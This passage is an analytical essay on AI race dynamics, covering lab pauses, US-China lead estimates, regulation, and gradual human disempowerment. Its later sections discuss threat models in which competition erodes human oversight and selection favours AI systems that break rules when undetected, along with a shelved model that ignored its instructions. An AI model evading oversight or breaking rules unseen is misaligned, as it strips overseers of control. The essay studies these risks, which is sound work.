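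Fear of legal liability could explain OpenAI's pauses equally well. Its agents had entered other people's computers without permission, and each further break-in would have made the company harder to defend in court. The September pause covered models that were using tools, which is how an agent reaches the outside world. A lawyer and a safety researcher would have recommended much the same thing, so we can't infer OpenAI's motive from what it stopped. Liability is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's delay in November, because Amodei wants a law under which a company that has followed every rule can still be sued for the damage it causes. Someone who mainly feared lawsuits would be more likely to ask for a law that protects companies that follow the rules.

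### What a delay costs

A pause is also cheaper when rivals are pausing. Suppose that a new model would bring its developer an extra $100 million a week, $30 million from customers with a new use for it and $70 million from customers who would otherwise buy a rival's newest model. If the developer delays by six weeks while the rival goes ahead, it loses $600 million. If both delay, the second group of customers has nothing newer to buy, and the developer loses only

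6 × $30 million = $180 million

This can't be why OpenAI stopped in the summer, since OpenAI paused first, but it may have made Anthropic's decision easier. Parrack estimates that by November, failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months. But Anthropic announced its delay before OpenAI published its statement, in which OpenAI proposed future limits instead of a matching pause.

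Investors don't seem to have minded the pause. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before, but rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports from Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors were also reacting to a proposed law that would restrain Anthropic's competitors. Still, people who expected the company to lose its position over six weeks would have sold.

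Parrack thinks going more slowly might even save time. A developer that rushes, causes an accident and has to stop for a month may get no further than one that kept to a steadier pace. This depends on how often accidents happen and how long they stop the work. A developer that loses one week in ten to accidents at full speed would gain by slowing down 5 percent to avoid them, but not by slowing down 20 percent.

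### Rules written by the leaders

Critics in the United States and China suspect a different motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to shape its industry's rules to protect itself. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the charge but judged that Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings about danger. After the first pacing essay, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto notes that other readers took it for marketing before the share sale.

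The marketing theory fits the first essay better than it fits the delay, which Amodei announced eleven days after investors had bought the shares. Critics got stronger evidence in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of the company's lobbyists publicly promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

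Rules can entrench the leading companies even if nobody intends them to. A $50 million audit would barely affect a company that has just raised $81.3 billion, but it could put a start-up out of business. Other rules, such as a required wait before a much more powerful model can help build its successor, fall hardest on the developer with the most powerful model. Amodei's proposals include both kinds. One way to judge them is by whether a smaller developer could meet the safety requirements at a reasonable cost, which will depend on details that Congress has yet to settle.

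Concerns about safety and liability together explain OpenAI's pauses well enough. Safety seems the most likely reason for Anthropic's delay in November, though it helped that the company had little to lose by delaying. These cases don't show what either company would do if a pause threatened its existence.

### Only as far as the lead allows

Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he considers this a significant risk to national security. The condition rules out less than it appears to. If American developers work at a fraction *f* of their normal speed for *T* months while China carries on as before, the lead shrinks by

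(1 − f) × T months

A seven-month lead would last seven months under a complete stop, fourteen at half speed, and twenty-eight at three-quarters speed.

But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels. A one-year delay would more than erase a seven-month American lead, so his own condition rules out the slowdown he wants unless the lead grows or China slows down too. This explains why he also asks Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, prevent smuggling, and stop Chinese developers from renting chips abroad. He believes such measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

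Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but objects that nobody has defined a lead in AI. It could be a lead in writing software, designing weapons or running factories, and Amodei doesn't explain how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. The objection is fair because a lead measured in months summarizes many tests, and a country could be seven months behind on average while equal in the one ability that military commanders care about.

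### China in the slipstream

The calculation above also assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. An article in ChinaTalk challenges this. Chinese developers learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They also copy methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training material months later for much less. The article compares them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader, sheltered from the wind. By this argument, Chinese developers would slow down if American developers did.

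ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that it would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American work in this way. The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found an average gap of about seven months between the public releases of comparable models. The second starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a research group in Washington, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Going by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, the institute expects this to produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 months, which leaves

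13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months

This is close to the gap Epoch measured. The agreement is encouraging, but other pairs of numbers would fit too. If computing power were worth only nine months and distillation two, China would still be seven months behind but would depend on America much less. The evidence on distillation is scarce and comes partly from experiments DeepSeek published in 2025.

The article also suggests that the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. That would make the gap about nine months, or fifteen or sixteen months without American help.

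The estimate implies that a developer can give up a lot of computing power and lose little ground. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25 months, if all four are worth the same amount of time. The table shows roughly where the lead would settle if American developers cut the computing power they use to improve their models.

| American advantage in computing power | Lead if China could not follow | Lead if following wins back half | Lead if following wins back 6.5 months |
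|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (no cut) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times (cut by half) | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 times (cut by three-quarters) | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

The last two columns start from the same facts but give very different results because they differ on how much China gains by following. If following always closes half the gap, American developers could use only a quarter of their computing power and stay ahead. If it always closes 6.5 months of the gap, they would lose their whole lead. A smaller gap presumably leaves China less to copy, which favours the first assumption, but nobody has measured the gain from following during a slowdown.

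ChinaTalk considers a second policy, under which American companies keep building models but test each one for longer before releasing it. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the real gap between the two countries might stay the same or even grow. The public would see weaker American models in the meantime. This policy protects the American lead better than a cut in computing power, but, like Musk's suggestion, it doesn't slow the development of dangerous abilities inside the laboratories.

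### Could China speed up by itself?

Chinese developers are short of chips, so they may have learned to use them more efficiently. Kumari cites a report in Fortune that some Chinese models can do about 75 percent of the engineering tasks tracked by one measurement company, at around a fifth of the price of American models. ChinaTalk answers that laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments and so should find more efficiency improvements, and that the best Chinese ideas spread to America too. This counters the claim that China will overtake America on efficiency alone, but it is less reassuring for American companies whose customers don't need the very best model.

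American developers are also trying to prevent copying. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic reports early signs that its measures have cut the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI reports that people it hired to extract hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. But resellers offer Chinese users access to Claude through foreign accounts. Developers also can't hide the code a model writes, or the steps it takes, from customers who use it to write software, and programming is the skill that matters most for building better AI.

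If the barriers work, China falls further behind but no longer slows down when America does. If they fail, America's lead stays short, but China still slows down when America does. American officials can count on a longer lead or on China slowing down with them, but not on both.

### More chips than months

Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power increasingly replaces researchers. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and he estimates that it could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

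These two figures fit a rule in which speed grows with the square root of computing power, since √3.5 is about 1.87. By that rule, an American laboratory that halved its research computing would still be about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart (√1.75). It could match that counterpart's speed using 29 percent of its own research computing, and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. Even if the two countries' models became equally good, America could run about nine times as many of them, which matters a great deal if Ding and Dafoe are right that power comes from using a technology widely.

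Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when American companies can't. Four Chinese laboratories of equal size would together have slightly more computing power than the one American laboratory (4 to 3.5), so by the square-root rule their joint project would be about 7 percent faster. Parrack also considers the objection that export controls might fail. Computing power doesn't protect a model from theft either, and Parrack writes that the laboratories are not on course to keep out a foreign state's spies. If China could steal the best model overnight, America would have no lead to use up by slowing down, however many chips it owned. Slowing down would at least give the laboratories time to improve their security.

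ChinaTalk and Parrack both conclude that the United States could slow down somewhat without China's agreement. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump against the plan. The estimates are uncertain enough that a cautious government might not want to use up the last few months of its lead, but they suggest that a modest slowdown would leave the United States ahead.

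### Law and inspectors

These estimates concern countries, and a single company has a much shorter lead over its American rivals. Amodei argues in his second essay that only a law can make every developer comply. He proposes that companies assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block a dangerous release. To control the pace, the law could cap the computing power that companies spend on improving their models, or forbid them to train a model beyond a certain level of ability without suitable safeguards. He prefers the second option, but it requires someone to measure a model's ability, and Anthropic found under its own policy that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had reached a given level.

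If a law made every American developer wait 60 days, none would fall behind another by waiting, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for waiting only 14 days. Thezvi doubts the plan goes far enough. He thinks the standards Anthropic wants others to copy are still badly inadequate, and that by competing at the frontier to set an example, the company also pushes its rivals to race.

Outside evaluators can start work before Congress acts. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. They would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. An evaluator could also reassure a company's rivals without revealing its secrets, as an inspector would in the race models. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company can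 end it, and is most likely to do so when the evaluators have something unwelcome to report.

### Two governments say no

The US government showed little interest in slowing down. Two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump called the efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to pull ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He said that whoever wins AI wins. European governments also ruled out halting AI, according to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026).

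Amodei's essay asked for both a slowdown and chip controls. Trump objected to the slowdown, while Beijing objected to the controls. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, warned that fearmongering and vicious competition would only disrupt AI governance. The controls make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they also give China a reason to distrust the invitation to join it.

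Both governments nevertheless took small steps later that month. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Four days later Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as morally binding, but no court can enforce it. He had said the previous weekend that the country was not going to put on the brakes, and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

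The accord could still help if it makes outside checks normal, since a later law could then require what companies already do. But it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a developer could satisfy the auditor, the committee and the controls while training new models as fast as its chips allow.

Amodei expects little from China at first. He thinks any agreement must either have strong verification or be so narrow that cheating would bring no decisive military advantage. Kumari sets out his levels of cooperation, which start with a ban on certain dangerous uses and go on to testing models for severe risks, a global standards body, and perhaps a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He considers a general limit on progress much harder, because the reward for breaking it could be enormous. Earlier arms limits likewise held best when rivals could detect cheating quickly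 or when cheating brought little benefit.

Other proposals start with verification. *AI 2040*, a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and others, proposes that the United States and China open their AI research to each other so that neither has to race against a rival whose work it can't see, an idea Kokotajlo discussed in an interview with Lawfare. This would be a much larger concession than anything either government has offered. The incident channel is more modest, but it may help a government determine whether an attack by a swarm of agents was an accident or an act of war.

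## What happens to human interests if competition no longer needs people?

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or months, but Dafoe's theory concerns much longer periods, over which small advantages add up, so it matters what competition rewards. In the last two centuries, competition often rewarded states and firms that treated people reasonably well, because they needed people's labour, taxes and consent. A government that wanted a large army, for example, needed healthy recruits who wouldn't mutiny. If machines could fight and work better than people, a state could win without treating people well.

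Being needed for their labour has protected people only where they could withhold it. The Black Death made labour scarce across much of Europe in the fourteenth century. Wages rose in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later bound their peasants to the land. Plantation owners in the Americas needed enslaved people's work and took it by force.

### The first farmers

Farming is the standard example of a way of life that outcompeted others without making the typical person better off. Growing cereals feeds many more people per acre than hunting and gathering, and farmers had children closer together, so they came to outnumber their neighbours. Ancient DNA shows that migrants descended from Anatolian farmers spread farming through much of Europe. Foragers who refused to farm couldn't stop the newcomers from taking the best land.

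The economist Samuel Bowles estimated in 2011 that the first cereal farmers got only about three-fifths as much food energy from an hour's work as foragers did. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, measured from their skeletons, with the heights that their DNA predicted. Relative to those predictions, early farmers were almost four centimetres shorter than the people before them. The Agta of the Philippines today work about thirty hours a week if they mainly farm and about twenty if they mainly forage.

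This evidence has gaps. Bowles had to rely on data from later foragers and from farmers using hand tools. Skeletons can be misleading because many diseases mark bone only if the patient survives for some time. A person with damaged bones may therefore have been hardier than a neighbour who died quickly and whose bones show no damage. Results also differ between regions, and skeletons can't show whether people liked having a house and a store of grain. Early farmers were probably less healthy than foragers, but it is harder to say that they were worse off overall.

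Farming still needed people, only more of them rather than healthier ones. Their descendants could eventually strike, vote and refuse to pay taxes.

### Music that doesn't pay

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a more extreme outcome. He challenged the belief that evolution tends to produce better forms of life, and imagined a future in which minds run as software and can copy themselves. In one scenario, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules that do it better, until the most successful minds consist entirely of these modules and perhaps nobody is conscious. In another, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, art and dancing may have evolved partly as ways to show off health and intelligence. If an easy test could certify the same qualities, these activities would take time and effort without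 giving any competitive advantage.

Suppose that a mind which only works can pay for one copy of itself a year, while a mind that spends a tenth of its income on music can pay for 0.9 of a copy. The first group doubles every year and the second grows 1.9 times. If they start out equal, after fifty years the workers outnumber the musicians by

(2 ÷ 1.9)⁵⁰ ≈ 13 to 1

The musicians have also multiplied enormously, so this harms them only if the two groups need something limited, such as electricity.

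Bostrom thought a country could not solve this alone, because if it taxed workers to support musicians, it would fall behind countries that didn't. He thought only global coordination could change what selection favors everywhere, and he called a world with such coordination a "singleton". A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a set of global rules with reliable enforcement. It would have to act before the minds it meant to restrain became too powerful.

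Nobody has built minds of this kind, and nobody may ever build them. But the logic applies to any trait that people value and that takes resources to maintain, once it no longer gives an advantage.

### Losing each tie

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming software minds, a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any plot by AI systems. They argue that the economy, the state and culture serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and none of the three can function without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

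Firms produce what people want because people earn wages and spend them on it. In the United States, labour has received around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and firms would sell more to each other and less to households. People might still grow richer from shares or welfare payments while directing an ever smaller part of the economy. In a worse case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford food. The change could also reinforce itself, because students won't spend years learning a job they expect to disappear, and employers will then have even more reason to use AI.

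Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a ruler can do. Automated police would remove that limit, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in this position to *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar income and so need their citizens less. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies. These two countries show that a government can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained both wealthy and democratic.

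Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful belief could spread even if it ruined the people who held it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data, and a few lines of text could later get another company's model to take on the same character. Sydney did little damage, but it survived partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

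Pressure in one sphere can weaken protection in another. If a government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, it replaces their wages but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also use the money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues think the pressure can start in any sphere, while *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it starts with culture, because culture forms the values people use to govern everything else. Its main evidence is that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. That is disputed. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election, they found no significant change in polarisation.

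### A firm that keeps its reviewers

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose to companies without it. Whether that happens depends partly on who pays for mistakes. Suppose two insurers use the same AI system to decide claims, at a cost of $2 a claim. The system makes a serious mistake in one claim out of 500, and each mistake does $2,500 of harm. Only the first insurer pays people to check the decisions, which costs another $3 a claim and catches three-quarters of the mistakes.

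| | Cost per claim with review | Cost per claim without review |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays $500 per mistake, customers bear the rest | $5.25 | $3.00 |
| Insurer pays the full $2,500 | $6.25 | $7.00 |
| Insurer pays in full, and the AI errs once in 5,000 claims | $5.13 | $2.50 |

In the first row, the careful insurer loses, although its reviewers prevent $3.75 of harm for every $3 they cost. If the two firms start with equal numbers of customers and the ratio of the rival's customers to the careful insurer's grows by 20 percent a year, the rival will have about six times as many after ten years. The careful insurer wins if insurers must pay for all the harm. A law requiring review would also protect it, at least until a foreign company without reviewers entered the market.

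The problem in the third row is harder to fix. Once the AI makes fewer than about one mistake in 625 claims, review costs more than the harm it prevents, and both insurers have good reason to stop reviewing. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects oversight to disappear this way, after months or years in which nobody has needed to correct anything. But the cost per claim leaves out the value of having reviewers who understand how the company treats its customers and can object to an unfair policy or take over if the system fails.

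Before competition stops needing people, there may be a long stage when human reviewers remain but approve whatever the AI recommends. *Who's in Charge* (2026) suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. Such teams could win because they are faster, even if their decisions drifted away from what their human members would have chosen on their own.

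### Dogs and wolves

Hendrycks, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, also argues that competition will make AI systems selfish. AI systems differ from each other, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. These conditions are enough for selection to occur, and AI systems could go through many generations in one human lifetime. The systems that spread fastest would tend to have weaker constraints, because an AI told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when it won't be detected. Companies that buy the more profitable system would therefore spread the less scrupulous one, even if nobody wanted an unscrupulous system.

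"Selfish" here describes any trait that spreads an AI at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends it. Being good at a job that someone used to do would qualify. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) even counts AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but also less alarming, because it would also apply, to a small degree, to a tractor that replaces farm workers.

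The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that selection applies to AI but not that it makes AI selfish. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) points out that dogs also evolved under selection, and most are friendly because breeders kept aggressive ones from reproducing. Flying became very safe in a competitive industry because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. Even hostile governments want weapons that obey them. His academic paper with Simon Friederich, also called *The Selfish Machine*, adds that developers copy each other's methods and redesign systems in large leaps, which reduces the role of blind selection. OpenAI acted like a breeder when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay within its instructions.

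But breeders can select only for traits they notice. Hendrycks observes that a system that merely appears useful can sell as well as one that is useful. Plane crashes are widely reported, but the insurer's customers may never learn that a machine wrongly rejected their claims.

The disagreement is mostly about who will control copying. Boudry agrees that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without supervision would be very dangerous. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. The three fear that current trends may soon make AI evolvable. Boudry replies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the danger is further off than they suggest. So far, people decide which models to train and release, though a developer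 that publishes a model for download gives up control over who copies and alters it.

Obedient AI would address Hendrycks's concern but not that of Kulveit and colleagues, because even a perfectly obedient system could take over the jobs that gave people bargaining power.

### Owners, voters and loyal machines

Owning the machines might not be enough for people to keep control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that English landowners had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. That took generations, and most landowners stayed comfortable, so the example is better evidence that owners could lose influence than that they could lose their livelihoods. Ownership would give less protection to the many people who own almost nothing.

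Voting may protect people whom competition no longer needs. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and rarely dare to cut them. This suggests that people don't lose their influence as soon as they stop being useful. But the retired have allies among workers, who expect to grow old themselves, and elections still rely on officials and soldiers to enforce the result. If AI replaced these workers, officials and soldiers too, votes would be easier to ignore.

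Lawmakers can set the terms of competition, as the insurers' liability shows. Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory oversight and taxes on AI revenue but regard them mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and countries without the rule may grow faster. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* concludes that governments should pass such taxes while they still need their citizens.

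Loyal AI systems might defend their users' interests. An AI delegate could read every new regulation and spot a bad contract. It could also negotiate with millions of other delegates, helping people reach agreements they could never organise themselves. But its negotiating strength would still depend on what its user could offer or refuse, so a loyal delegate is most valuable while people still have votes, property or work to bargain with.

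A rich society can also choose to be less efficient to keep people in charge. If it grows by 2.5 percent a year and a rival grows by 3 percent, after fifty years it will be 3.4 times as rich as before, and the rival's economy will have grown by only 28 percent relative to its own. That seems a small sacrifice. But if full automation let the rival grow by 20 percent a year while the first society grew by 3 percent, the rival's economy would grow 21-fold relative to the first society's in twenty years. The first society might still live well, but only if its rival left it alone.

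*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) raises the further objection that accounts like this one assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, unrest and new governments long before machines could run the police. Such a reaction is likely if the losses come suddenly, but less likely if incomes rise throughout, since few people protest against losing influence while their lives improve.

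These objections make a permanent loss of control less likely but do not rule it out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) identifies the danger as losing every realistic means of changing the arrangements, rather than letting AI do work that people used to do. By that standard, the insurer's dismissal of its reviewers is reversible if a court can order it to rehire them.

### A single power

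If competition itself is the danger, one possible remedy is to end it. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argued that rivalry would eventually end in a single world state with a monopoly on organised violence, because war becomes more destructive and peoples keep struggling for recognition. He presented this as a long-run tendency, so it doesn't offer a solution in time for advanced AI. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend a narrower authority, with "absolute and complete" centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

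A single power would probably slow technology down. *Technological Change and the International System* examined two hundred years of adoption and found that countries take up new technologies faster when power is spread among more states. Slower adoption would give people time to fix mistakes but also make them wait longer for useful inventions.

The Tokugawa shogunate kept Japan at peace for over two centuries, but only the arrival of foreign ships exposed how weak it had become. A world government would have no foreigners to expose its failures. If it also had automated police, it wouldn't need the loyalty of soldiers, and a bad government might last indefinitely. A world government meant to prevent competition from eroding human influence could then cause the same loss, and much faster.

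Endless competition at least leaves many governments, and some may treat people better than others do, which gives other governments an example to copy or their people a place to flee to. That protection weakens if the states that treat people worst also become the strongest. *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), which Dafoe co-wrote, warns that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

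States have options between the two extremes. Bostrom's definition would allow global rules without a world government. Those rules could cover a single matter, such as whether AI systems may copy themselves unsupervised, while states compete over everything else. The enforcers would have to be strong enough to stop any country from cheating, but the countries together would need to be able to replace them. The International Atomic Energy Agency meets only the second condition, since it can report a violation but can't end one by itself.
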